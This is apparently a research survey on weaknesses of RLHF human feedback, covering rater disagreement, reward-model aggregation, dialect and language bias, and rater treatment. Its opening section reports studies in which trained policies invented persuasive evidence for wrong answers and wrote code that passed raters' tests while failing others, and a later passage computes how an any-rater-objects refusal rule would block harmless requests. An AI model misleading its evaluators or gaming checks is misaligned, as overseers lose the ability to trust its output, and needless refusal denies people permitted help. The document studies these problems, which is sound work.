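| Share of wrong responses that raters accepted | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters' approval rose, but the policies' true accuracy barely changed. With the task-specific reward model, raters ended up judging answers less accurately than chance. Reduced effort does not explain this, because raters used the full three minutes on stories both before and after the policies were trained, and spent slightly longer on programs written after training. The trained policies invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers. They also wrote programs that were harder to read and could pass all of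 a rater's tests while failing others. Policies trained on true correctness instead became more accurate, and their wrong responses misled raters far less often.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) argues that faults in the experiment inflated the effect. The reward models for the story task never saw the stories, so they could reward a plausible argument without being able to check it. The policy saw only the beginning of each story, and by GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of these extracts contained too little information to answer the question. In the critics' reproduction of the original set-up, the policy gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

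They repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both the policy and the reward model the full story, switched to a newer language model and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the newer language model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance. Access to the full story therefore made a large difference, but the comparison does not show whether the policy or the reward model needed it more.

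*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They argue that many companies shorten texts to save computation, and say they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to read it. The critics answer that Wen and colleagues did not mention these choices in the original paper and presented their training as standard practice.

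The critics repeated only one of the three experiments and did not test human raters. They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. Wen and colleagues' results are best read as showing what can happen when a reward depends on how convincing a response is and the judge can't check whether it is true. The results are weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF has this effect or how large the effect is.

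### Helping raters judge better

In a debate, two AI models argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Each debater is meant to expose errors in the other's argument that the judge would have missed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) found that debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), which still left them wrong more than 40% of the time. The paper also claims a benefit on related subtopics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but with a p-value of 1.0 this is no evidence of a real effect.

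AI judges gave mixed results in the same study. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%. The fall could be due to chance (p = 0.068). A developer who planned to train on debate verdicts would first have to test the judge they intended to use.

Debate seems to help most when the debaters have information that the judge lacks. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reviews experiments in which only the debaters could read a story. Debate could beat consultancy, where a single model argues for one answer, because the debaters showed the judge relevant passages. The gains over consultancy were smaller in mathematics, coding and logic. Debate can fail if an argument is persuasive but too hard for the judge to evaluate.

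Short debates may not be enough to help judges who lack full access to the text. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) cites experiments from 2022 in which such judges gained little from short exchanges. The paper itself found that models argue more persuasively for what they believe. This should favour the truth when their beliefs are correct, but it would make their errors more convincing when they are mistaken.

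AI-written critiques are less demanding for the judge, since a model only points out possible faults in a response. Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested a version in which they trained the strong model to write critiques that helped the weak one label responses. None of the four methods they tuned by hand, including this one, recovered more than 23% of the performance gap on chat preferences. The judge in that experiment was a very small model, so human judges might benefit more from critiques. Wen and colleagues point out that most studies of AI assistance, including critiques and debate, do not test it on subtle, misleading errors, which matter most if training teaches a policy to persuade.

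More time and expertise should help too, but they are expensive and do not guarantee accuracy. The correct answers to the story questions came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, while individual raters with three minutes made errors on more than 40% of questions even before RLHF. That comparison does not isolate the effect of time, because the groups also pooled their judgements and did not face a model's argument. The programmers were misled despite their experience, and unlimited time was not enough in the summarisation experiment that Casper and colleagues cite.

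### Mathematical proofs

Research mathematics shows how hard it can be for people to check a model's output. In February 2026, OpenAI published a model's attempts at ten research-level problems set by leading experts. The problems call for complete arguments in specialised fields, so checkers cannot just compare a final answer with a reference. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that correctness "is hard to establish without expert review".

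A formal proof removes most of the work of checking a proof by hand. The author writes it in a language such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. In August 2026, OpenAI released Lean proofs of ten results on long-standing problems, along with a 249-page manuscript. Quartz (2026) reported that the proofs did not contain "sorry", the word that marks an unproved step in Lean. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, but they don't need to follow the proof.

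## Whose preferences does a varied group of raters teach?

Many requests to a chatbot have no single best answer. RLHF usually trains one policy on all the raters' labels, so when raters want different things, some of them get less of what they want. Which raters lose out depends on who is in the group, which responses they compare, and how the reward model combines their choices.

### Why careful raters disagree

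Zhang and colleagues identified pairs in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 where raters preferred opposite responses and at least one rater felt strongly. These contested pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples from each dataset and noted the apparent causes of disagreement. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
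|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 53 words or 356 on whether to give a gold or silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Lists or headings in a comparison of two hot pots | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | "Pretend you are a postgresql server" | 20% | 22% |
| Taste | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | How much physics to use in explaining Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
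| Safety | Whether to describe ways of physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Two ways of refusing | Replies to a loaded question about an ethnic group | 20% | 0% |
| Refusing or complying | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| What the model can do | Whether to attempt a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |
| Errors | A wrong algorithm for a problem in number theory | 14% | 24% |

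Length is the most common cause of disagreement between raters. On average they may prefer longer answers, but individuals want different amounts of detail. Disagreements about safety appear mostly in MultiPref, which includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data. Raters can also disagree about answers that contain errors, since some overlook a mistake or mind it less than others do.

Standard reward models give the two responses in a contested pair clearly different scores, when ideally the scores would be similar. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on HelpSteer2 to predict the raters' combined scores on a five-point scale. Its scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed on a winner, 1.34 when some strongly preferred one response and some the other, and 0.86 when most called the pair a tie. A policy trained on these rewards would learn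 to take one side of a contested question almost as firmly as it learns to avoid an obvious mistake.

The researchers also tried to detect contested pairs from the size of the gap. Standard reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Training on every rater's label instead of the majority's choice did not help.

### Measuring the diversity of raters

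The simplest way to measure the diversity of a rater pool is to count who is in it. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) report in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that 115 raters produced Anthropic's public comparisons, and that the data do not record which rater gave each label. Counting raters does not show whether their backgrounds affect their ratings. To find out, researchers compare agreement within groups with agreement between them, and calculate how much of the variation in ratings is explained by group membership.

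Raters' demographics can reveal little about their individual preferences and still determine what a reward model learns. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of an equally large second group prefer the more formal of two responses. Two raters from the same group agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), and two from different groups agree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). The difference between the groups accounts for only 4% of the variance in votes (0.01 of 0.25), and knowing a rater's group raises the chance of guessing their vote correctly only from 50% to 60%. Yet a developer who hired only from the first group would find a clear majority for the formal response, and hiring only from the second would reverse that result.

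### PRISM and DICES

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They included samples from Britain and the United States that roughly matched each country's census. Participants described themselves in a survey and then talked to chatbots about subjects they chose, some neutral and some controversial or close to their values. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant scored every answer on a slider. The dataset links each score to a profile of the person who gave it.

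Participants broadly agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, giving these qualities average importance scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. They were much more divided over whether a model should reflect their values, with an average score of 54 and a standard deviation of 26.

The models' ranking depended on who was rating them. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than it did overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall. Some of these shifts may be noise, because Kirk and colleagues found that rankings also varied considerably between random samples of 100 people.

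No model was the favourite of a majority. In the American sample, the most popular model had a 45% chance of being someone's favourite when compared with three random others, well above the 25% expected if all models were equally popular. The researchers also simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. Smaller groups more often chose a less popular model, and groups drawn from one part of the population tended to choose models that everyone else liked less.

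PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so they rarely judged the same answers. In the main part of DICES, every rater judged every conversation. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023, *DICES Dataset*) recruited 123 Americans, aiming for equal numbers from each combination of three age groups and four ethnic groups. The raters judged the safety of 350 conversations, in many of which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, leaving 104 judgements of each conversation. One sign of poor work was giving every conversation the same label, so this check could also exclude someone who sincerely found nothing unsafe.

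Raters gave "safe" as their answer just over 60% of the time and "unsafe" 33% of the time, but they disagreed a lot about individual conversations. Among the ethnic groups, Latino raters agreed with each other most when measured by inter-rater reliability, which allows for chance, while white raters agreed most when measured by how often they chose their group's most popular answer. Aroyo and colleagues conclude that some demographic traits matter more than others for judgements of safety, but acknowledge that they cannot yet fully separate sincere differences of opinion from rater error or poor task design.

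### Community Alignment

Even a diverse group of raters cannot express a preference if every response they are shown goes against it. To see how often this happens, Meta's Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each of 20 everyday prompts, participants chose among an ordinary answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 and three answers the researchers had prepared. One of these was balanced, and the other two reflected opposite ends of a scale of values.

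The analysis used two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression. In all five countries, participants' choices varied widely on both scales. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, their answers almost always favored secular values and self-expression. Only 41% of participants scored within the models' range.

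The survey probably overstates how much people differ. The main analysis left out every case in which a participant chose the ordinary answer. Each participant also saw only about seven prompts per scale, if the researchers divided the prompts evenly. People choosing at random among the three prepared answers would then get scores between 0 and 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.15. These problems don't explain why the models' answers were so similar.

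Developers usually sample the responses for a comparison independently, so one typical answer does not make another less likely. Zhang, Milli and colleagues instead asked a single model to write four responses that represented diverse values. The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one that stressed security from 30% to 53%.

The researchers then tested whether models could learn a particular value from each kind of set. GPT-4o chose the response in each set that best matched the value, and later compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. When fine-tuned on independently sampled responses, the trained model won about half the time, as expected if it had learned nothing. When fine-tuned on the more varied responses, it won about 70–90% of the time. Because GPT-4o both chose the training responses and judged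 the results, the experiment shows that varied responses let a model learn a consistent preference, but not how well it would learn from real people.

The team used this method to collect Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters from the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions differ on the same prompt.

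### How well demographics predict an individual's judgement

In the Community Alignment survey, country was a poor guide to a person's values, since every combination of values was common in all five countries. In PRISM, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists, and Kirk and colleagues report that people's preferences differed even when the question was the same. Identity had some influence on what people chose to discuss, with older participants more likely to ask about elections and travel. But only 11% of the estimated effects of identity on topics were statistically significant at the 1% level.

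In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) note that raters who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. Balancing a pool by age, sex and ethnicity therefore protects against an obviously skewed sample, but does not ensure that the pool includes every common point of view. A reward model that assigned each person the average preferences of their demographic group would often mispredict what that person prefers.

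### How a reward model combines conflicting preferences

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include the rater's identity, the instructions the rater followed, the day of the week and a momentary lapse of attention. The reward model must give each response one score regardless of hidden context, so it has to average over these contexts in some way.

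Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C, from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Nobody makes a mistake, and the developer collects equal numbers of labels for every pair. These are the shares of raters who prefer the response in each row to the one in each column:

| | A | B | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| **B** | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
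| **C** | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most raters prefer A to B, and most prefer A to C. But a Bradley–Terry model fitted to these labels ranks B first, with a reward 0.31 higher than A's and 1.55 higher than C's. It predicts that 58% of raters would choose B over A, but only 40% do. If the three responses start out equally likely, the ideal policy at τ = 0.1 gives B about 95% of the time.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited labels on evenly sampled pairs, a reward model that can assign any score to any response ranks responses by their average win rate. This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point each time a voter ranks a rival below it. If the first group makes up a share p of the raters, A's average win rate is p and B's is 1 − p/2, so A comes first only if p is above two-thirds.

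B may well be the fairer choice, because everyone ranks it first or second while 40% of raters rank A last. But the developer has adopted this voting rule without deciding to, and the result depends on which responses happen to be in the data. If the developer had left out C, which nobody ranks first, A would have won by 60% to 40%. Disagreement of this kind can change which response comes first, whereas random errors shrink the gap between two responses but keep their order.

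The Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If more than a third of the first group pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall below 60% and A would come first. To do this deliberately, raters would need to know roughly how others were voting.

### Strong and weak preferences

A comparison records which response a rater prefers but not how much the choice matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of an assistant for college applicants, most of them from high-income families who would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users each lose one unit of benefit when the assistant mentions the grants, while the other 20% each gain ten. Users then gain 1.2 units on average. But 80% of labels favour leaving the grants out, so an answer that mentions them gets a reward 1.39 lower.

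The Bradley–Terry ranking matches the ranking by average benefit if hidden context adds the same pattern of variation to every response. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only comparisons can guarantee this match in general, even with unlimited labels. They also warn that average benefit can be a dangerous target, because a few people with extreme preferences could dominate it.

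Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision, measures the possible loss by distortion. This is the ratio of the highest average benefit available to the average benefit of the chosen option, in the worst case that fits the raters' rankings. In the example with A, B and C, give each rater one point of benefit to divide among the responses without contradicting their ranking:

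- If the first group values only A and the second is almost indifferent, A's average benefit is 0.73 and B's is 0.13. Choosing B is then 5.5 times worse than choosing A.
- If the first group is almost indifferent and the second values only B, A's average benefit is 0.2 and B's is 0.6. Choosing A is then three times worse than choosing B.

These are the worst cases for each choice, so the distortion is 5.5 for B and 3 for A. The labels are identical in both cases, so a developer would need other evidence, such as ratings of how much each response matters, to tell which applied. A is the safer choice by this measure, but distortion ignores how likely the worst case is.

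### Predicting a range of scores

A distributional reward model predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained such models on Anthropic's data, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The models' inputs did not include which instruction a rater had followed. The researchers tested the models on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. They scored each response either by the average of its predicted range or by a value near the bottom of that range.

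| Reward model | Preferred the harmful response to a jailbreak | Agreed with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels, single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness labels, single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both kinds of label, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both kinds, range of scores, average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both kinds, range of scores, near the bottom | 13.4% | 66.2% |

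A helpful but harmful answer has a wide range of scores because it does well under one rating instruction and poorly under the other. Using a score near the bottom of that range as the reward therefore penalises the answer. The same rule penalises any response that divides raters, including one that suits a minority very well, so it would steer a policy towards answers that nobody strongly dislikes.

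The method works less well when the disagreement comes from ordinary differences between people. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model of this kind on MultiPref and HelpSteer2. It scored 0.55 and 0.57 at detecting contested pairs, and was much worse than standard models at predicting which response raters preferred. Their own versions, which also learned from how strongly raters preferred a response, scored between 0.58 and 0.65 at detection with little or no loss of accuracy. Those scores are better than the standard models', which were below 0.5, but still closer to guessing than to reliable detection.

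### Protecting the worst-off group

MaxMin-RLHF, a method from 2024, sorts raters into groups by their preferences and fits a reward model to each group. It then trains the policy to maximise the reward of whichever group is worst off. Suppose each group in the example gives its first, second and third choices rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Without the KL penalty, the best policy gives A one-third and B two-thirds of the time, so both groups get an average reward of 1.33.

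This policy would be the same if the second group made up only 1% of raters, so a small group with unusual tastes can have as much influence as everyone else combined. The method also has to compare rewards between groups, which cannot be done from preference labels alone. Adding one point to all of the second group's rewards would fit its labels equally well, but the policy would then give A two-thirds of the time. Zhang and colleagues point out that tests of this method, and of several others for handling varied preferences, used simulated rather than real disagreements.

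### Several reward models at once

Halpern and colleagues replace the single reward model with a small set of weighted ones. They call the set pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the reward models that score one response higher equals the share of raters who prefer it. For example, if 60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and all prefer B to C, a set of two reward models would be perfectly calibrated if one ranked the responses A, B, C with a weight of 0.6 and the other ranked them B, C, A with a weight of 0.4.

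The method requires no information about who the raters are, but it needs several ratings of each pair to estimate how opinion divides. Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, but that a small set can come close. The number of reward models needed grows at most in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the average squared error in the shares. To build a set in practice, they add one reward model at a time, training each to correct the error that remains. In their experiments, these sets matched how raters divided more closely than any single reward model could.

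A calibrated set may not match real groups of people. If half the raters rank three responses A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits 50–50. The same happens if half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B. In the first population B is everyone's second choice, while in the second it is half the raters' favourite and the other half's last choice. Pairwise comparisons cannot distinguish the two populations unless the data show which choices came from the same rater.

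Developers must also train and store a policy for each reward model and then decide how to use them. They could show users several answers, let users choose a policy, or pick a policy at random according to the weights. Random choice preserves variety but satisfies fewer people. In the choice between A and B, always giving A suits 60% of users, while giving A 60% of the time and B 40% suits only 52% on average.

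### A reward model for each person

Personal reward models avoid a compromise, but they require much more data from each rater. The median rater made 19 comparisons in PRISM and 67 in Community Alignment. An estimate of how often someone prefers the shorter answer, for example, has at best a margin of error of about 22 percentage points with 19 comparisons and about 12 with 67. Methods that learn from fewer comparisons have to assume that people's tastes follow a few common patterns. Ghafouri and colleagues add that personalisation makes sense only if the person has a stable preference, which many raters' repeated judgements call into doubt.

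Halpern and colleagues also warn that personal models could create echo chambers. For example, a user who likes to hear agreement would get more of it. Prompting is a simpler way to handle the most common causes of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Users who care about length or format can say so, and a policy that follows instructions can satisfy them without a separate reward model.

### The case for a single standard

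Some disagreements should not lead to different answers for different people. Kirk and colleagues contrast asking for the capital of France with asking whether abortion is wrong. If some raters miss a factual error, a reward model designed to preserve disagreement might wrongly treat their votes as evidence of a legitimate alternative view. PRISM participants broadly agreed that answers should be factual, which suggests that most users would accept a common standard of accuracy.

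The argument against personal reward models for safety is that harm can fall on people other than the user. Someone who wants help with a crime may prefer the answer that provides it, and a personal reward model would learn this preference. Halpern and colleagues accept that people may agree enough about safety for a single reward model to be appropriate. They also prove that developers can remove outlying reward models from a calibrated set and lose only a limited amount of calibration, but the guarantee is loose. It only ensures that outliers have at most half the weight if an outlier is defined as a reward model that disagrees with raters at least three times as often as the best possible one does.

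Developers still have to decide whose standard to use. In DICES, safety experts and the majority of raters disagreed about 34% of the conversations. The experts saw a problem that the majority did not in 30% of conversations, and the majority saw one that the experts did not in only 4%. Training on the majority's labels would produce a more permissive model than the experts wanted. But these experts worked for the company and helped write its rating guidelines, so their labels show what the company's policy requires, not necessarily what is safe. Aroyo and colleagues argue that safety depends partly on social and cultural setting.

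Zhang and colleagues mention another possible standard, which is to refuse whenever any rater thinks the model should. This rule becomes stricter as the number of raters grows. If each rater has an independent 2% chance of mistakenly objecting to a harmless request, a panel of five would block it about 10% of the time, while the 104 raters in DICES would block it about 88% of the time.

A developer who can record the hidden context can set a single standard deliberately. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that a developer who knows which instruction each rater followed could train separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness and combine them explicitly. The developer could then require every answer to meet a minimum harmlessness score, regardless of its helpfulness score. With a single reward model trained on mixed labels, the balance between the two depends on how many labels of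 each kind the developer happened to collect.

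## Which groups do ratings disadvantage, and how are raters treated?

A reward model can be unfair to a group by scoring equally good responses differently because they use or concern that group's language, or by making more mistakes about that group's responses. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) formally defines fairness for both cases. Counterfactual fairness requires, roughly, that a judgement stay the same when only the group changes. Equal accuracy requires the reward model to match human preferences about equally often in every group.

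A reward model can rank responses within a minority dialect accurately and still put that dialect at a disadvantage. Suppose the model takes one point off every response in the dialect. Its accuracy within the dialect does not change, because the responses keep the same order, but each one now scores lower than an equally good response in the standard variety.

Overall accuracy can also hide a large gap between groups, as in this invented example:

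| Test pairs | Share of the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard variety | 95% | 90% |
| Minority dialect | 5% | 60% |
| All pairs | 100% | 88.5% |

If the model tossed a coin over every dialect pair, its overall accuracy would still be 88%.

Training compares responses to the same prompt, so a bonus or penalty that depends only on the prompt's dialect cancels out. But penalizing a response for its dialect trains the policy to avoid that dialect.

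### African American Language

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language (AAL), a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. The researchers compared it with White Mainstream English (WME), which other researchers call Standard American English. They took 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse response, from the benchmark RewardBench and rewrote them in AAL with rule-based programs. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

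All 17 models were less accurate on the AAL versions. Accuracy fell by 1 to 7 percentage points, with an average of 4, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. On the iPhone question, one model preferred a refusal when the text was in WME but preferred the response that gave a PIN when it was in AAL.

The researchers then compared scores for the same response in both varieties. Every model scored the WME version higher on average, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. When the prompt was in AAL, the gap was still 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations. A policy trained on such scores would learn to answer AAL speakers in WME, although Mire and colleagues did not train one to confirm this.

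The study's main weakness is that it used two programs to rewrite text into AAL. Reviewers who spoke AAL rated one program's output only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness, so the reward models may have penalised awkward text rather than the dialect. On 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, six models preferred WME, nine preferred AAL and two had no clear preference. But those texts came mostly from social media and had no prompts, unlike the material reward models usually score. The evidence for the accuracy gap and for steering towards WME comes entirely from the rewritten text.

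*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) argues that artificial text understates the effects of real dialect, the opposite of what Mire and colleagues' two datasets suggest. All six language models it tested favoured standard continuations of text in the dialect, but they were predicting text rather than scoring it, as reward models do.

A later test, *The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026), found a much smaller and less consistent bias. Elle gave ten reward models the same reasoning problems in the standard variety and in the dialect, with the same correct answer after both versions. Eight models showed a significant gap in score, but its direction depended on the task. On average, the models favoured the standard variety for algorithm problems and the dialect for logic and planning, and no task showed an effect larger than 0.25 standard deviations. Because only the problem's dialect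 changed, this gap would largely cancel out in training. The study therefore does not contradict Mire and colleagues' finding about the dialect of responses.

It is also unclear whether AAL speakers want chatbots to use AAL with them. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers found a chatbot that used AAL less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used the standard variety. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites other studies in which Black users found corrections of their dialect hurtful and wanted to choose when a model used the dialect. Users would not have that choice with a policy trained to avoid AAL.

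### Languages and cultures

Reward models can give higher scores to text in languages that appear less often in their training data. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) had four reward models and four prompted language models score the same prompts and responses in 23 languages. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic usually scored near the top, and English, French and Italian near the bottom. For the reward models, the rank correlation between a language's average score and its share of text on the web was −0.81.

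Developers often use a reward model as a filter that accepts every response above a fixed score, which lets through more bad responses in a language that the model scores too high. On safety prompts, one reward model ranked 93% of English pairs and 87% of Ukrainian pairs correctly, but the same threshold accepted 23% of English responses and 67% of Ukrainian ones. A poor answer to the loaded question "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?" scored −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, so the filter accepted it only in Ukrainian. Ukrainian speakers would get a much weaker safety filter, and developers who checked only pairwise accuracy would barely notice.

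A separate threshold for each language would help, but it requires a program that identifies the language. When Zhou and colleagues wrapped Hindi content in English, such a program labelled 44% of the prompts as English, and the acceptance rate rose from 50% to 75%.

They also suggest that a policy could learn to raise its reward by switching languages. Their main experiment does not test this, because it translated the prompt and the response together.

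Translated benchmarks can also miss knowledge that is specific to a culture. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models in ten languages on picking the one culturally appropriate response out of four. The best model averaged 76.5%, with 83.4% in German and 69.9% in Arabic. Reward models generally did better in languages with more data, but the questions differed between cultures, so some sets may have been harder.

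These differences seem to carry over to policies. The researchers trained a policy with each of 17 reward models and tested it on cultural tasks, some of which GPT-4o graded. The reward models' accuracy on their benchmark explained more than 60% of the variation in the policies' results, while accuracy on a translated general benchmark explained less than 10%.

### Stereotypes and stated identity

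A reward model can also treat groups unequally when a response is about them. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, had reward models choose between sentences that fitted a stereotype and sentences that contradicted it. Leading models avoided stereotypes about race and religion but preferred those about gender and profession. These preferences partly cancel when averaged, so a biased model can look neutral. Across 24 models, a higher RewardBench score correlated with avoiding racial stereotypes (0.56) but not with avoiding gender stereotypes (−0.37, which could be chance with so few models).

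In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on answers from a legal advice forum, then tested it on pairs of identical answers, one beginning "I am a woman" and the other "I am a man". The model preferred the woman's version about 90% of the time. It also preferred "I am black" to "I am white" about 79% of the time, so this kind of bias can favor the group that usually faces discrimination. The bias can still cause mistakes. When the better of two different answers began "I am a man" and the worse one "I am a woman", accuracy fell by 9 percentage points from 79%. Few real answers begin this way, so the test shows that the model is sensitive to stated identity but not how often this affects training.

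Reward models can also favour some groups' opinions. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven older reward models with survey answers from 60 groups of Americans. The models came closest to the views of Southerners with less formal education, and the ranking of groups by closeness was similar across models (average rank correlation 0.67).

Differences in average score are harder to interpret when groups write different texts. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found that eight reward models gave significantly different average scores to research abstracts from eight academic fields. The subject or style of the abstracts could explain the differences, and comparing academic fields provides little evidence about how the models treat demographic groups.

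Personalising reward models does not make them equally accurate for everyone. *PAFO* (2026) reports that, on one dataset, three personalisation methods were all substantially less accurate for people with uncommon preferences, because the models had fewer examples to learn from.

### How raters' identities and beliefs affect harm labels

Some of these biases may come from the raters. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) studied how people's beliefs affect which online posts they consider toxic. In one study, 173 raters judged 571 posts, and in another, 641 raters all judged the same 12 posts. Raters who were more conservative or scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. A model trained on their labels could learn to tolerate insults against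 Black people and to penalise African American English.

Later studies also found differences between groups. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) used separate pools of African American and LGBTQ raters and found that raters' ethnicity and sexual orientation were related to how they rated online comments. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) asked people to rate how safe AI-generated images were for themselves and for others, from 0 (completely safe) to 4 (completely unsafe).

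| Average rating | Men | Women | White raters | Black raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful to you | 0.85 | 1.08 | 0.77 | 1.20 |
| Harmful to others | 1.24 | 1.33 | 1.15 | 1.35 |

The gap between Black and white raters was 0.43 points when they judged harm to themselves and 0.20 when they judged harm to others. The question a developer asks can therefore change how much the make-up of the rater pool matters. Average ratings hardly differed by age.

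*Just a strange pic* (2025), another study of generated images, also found that women gave higher harm ratings than men, both for themselves and for others. The gap between these two ratings was larger among White raters than among other raters. This gap stayed almost the same when the researchers left out 200 images depicting race or nationality, so those subjects alone did not explain it.

### Screening out the minority

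Developers often remove raters who disagree too much with the others, assuming they are careless. On questions of opinion, this can remove honest raters before careless ones. Suppose 70% of raters sincerely consider a set of responses safe and 30% consider them unsafe. A rater in the majority will agree with another rater chosen at random 70% of the time, a rater in the minority 30% of the time, and someone who tosses a coin 50% of the time. A screen based on agreement would therefore drop the sincere minority before the coin-tosser, and it would keep anyone who clicked "safe" every time without reading.

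Including items with clear answers makes the screen fairer. In this example, minority raters would outscore the coin-tosser if all careful raters agreed on at least 29% of the items.

Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested three such screens on two datasets whose creators had already marked some raters as unreliable. The datasets were DICES and a survey of 207 crowdworkers, 40 of them marked as unreliable. On the survey, no screen classified raters more accurately than treating everyone as reliable. On DICES, two screens did, but only when they removed fewer than 10% of raters. Removing more than about 5% made the average ratings less like those of the reliable raters, and the screens usually reduced the variety of opinion.

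Most unreliable raters gave answers similar to everyone else's. Those who stood out tended to repeat one answer rather than answer at random, which helps explain why screens for unusual answers missed them. For DICES this result is partly circular, because its creators had treated repeating one label as a sign of poor work. The study measures the loss of minority opinions, but not whether the screens removed more people from particular demographic groups. If opinions differ between groups, as they do about harm, a screen could also remove more people from some groups than others.

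Academic publishing can encourage such screening. According to *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024), reviewers may ask for agreement statistics and take low agreement as a sign of poor data. One dataset creator interviewed for the paper warned that majority voting can "squash or stifle diverse opinions". *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) advises developers to find out why raters disagree and, if possible, improve the instructions before filtering anything.

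### Pay, time and disturbing material

The best-known account of harm to raters is Billy Perrigo's January 2023 report in *TIME* on workers in Kenya who labelled text for OpenAI through the contractor Sama. They took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour. The text included graphic descriptions of child sexual abuse, murder and torture, and the four workers Perrigo interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally. OpenAI used the labels to build a detector for toxic text, not to rank chatbot responses.

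Low pay is also common on crowdwork platforms. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara et al., 2018) analysed 3.8 million tasks and found median earnings of about $2 an hour. Only 4% of workers earned more than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour.

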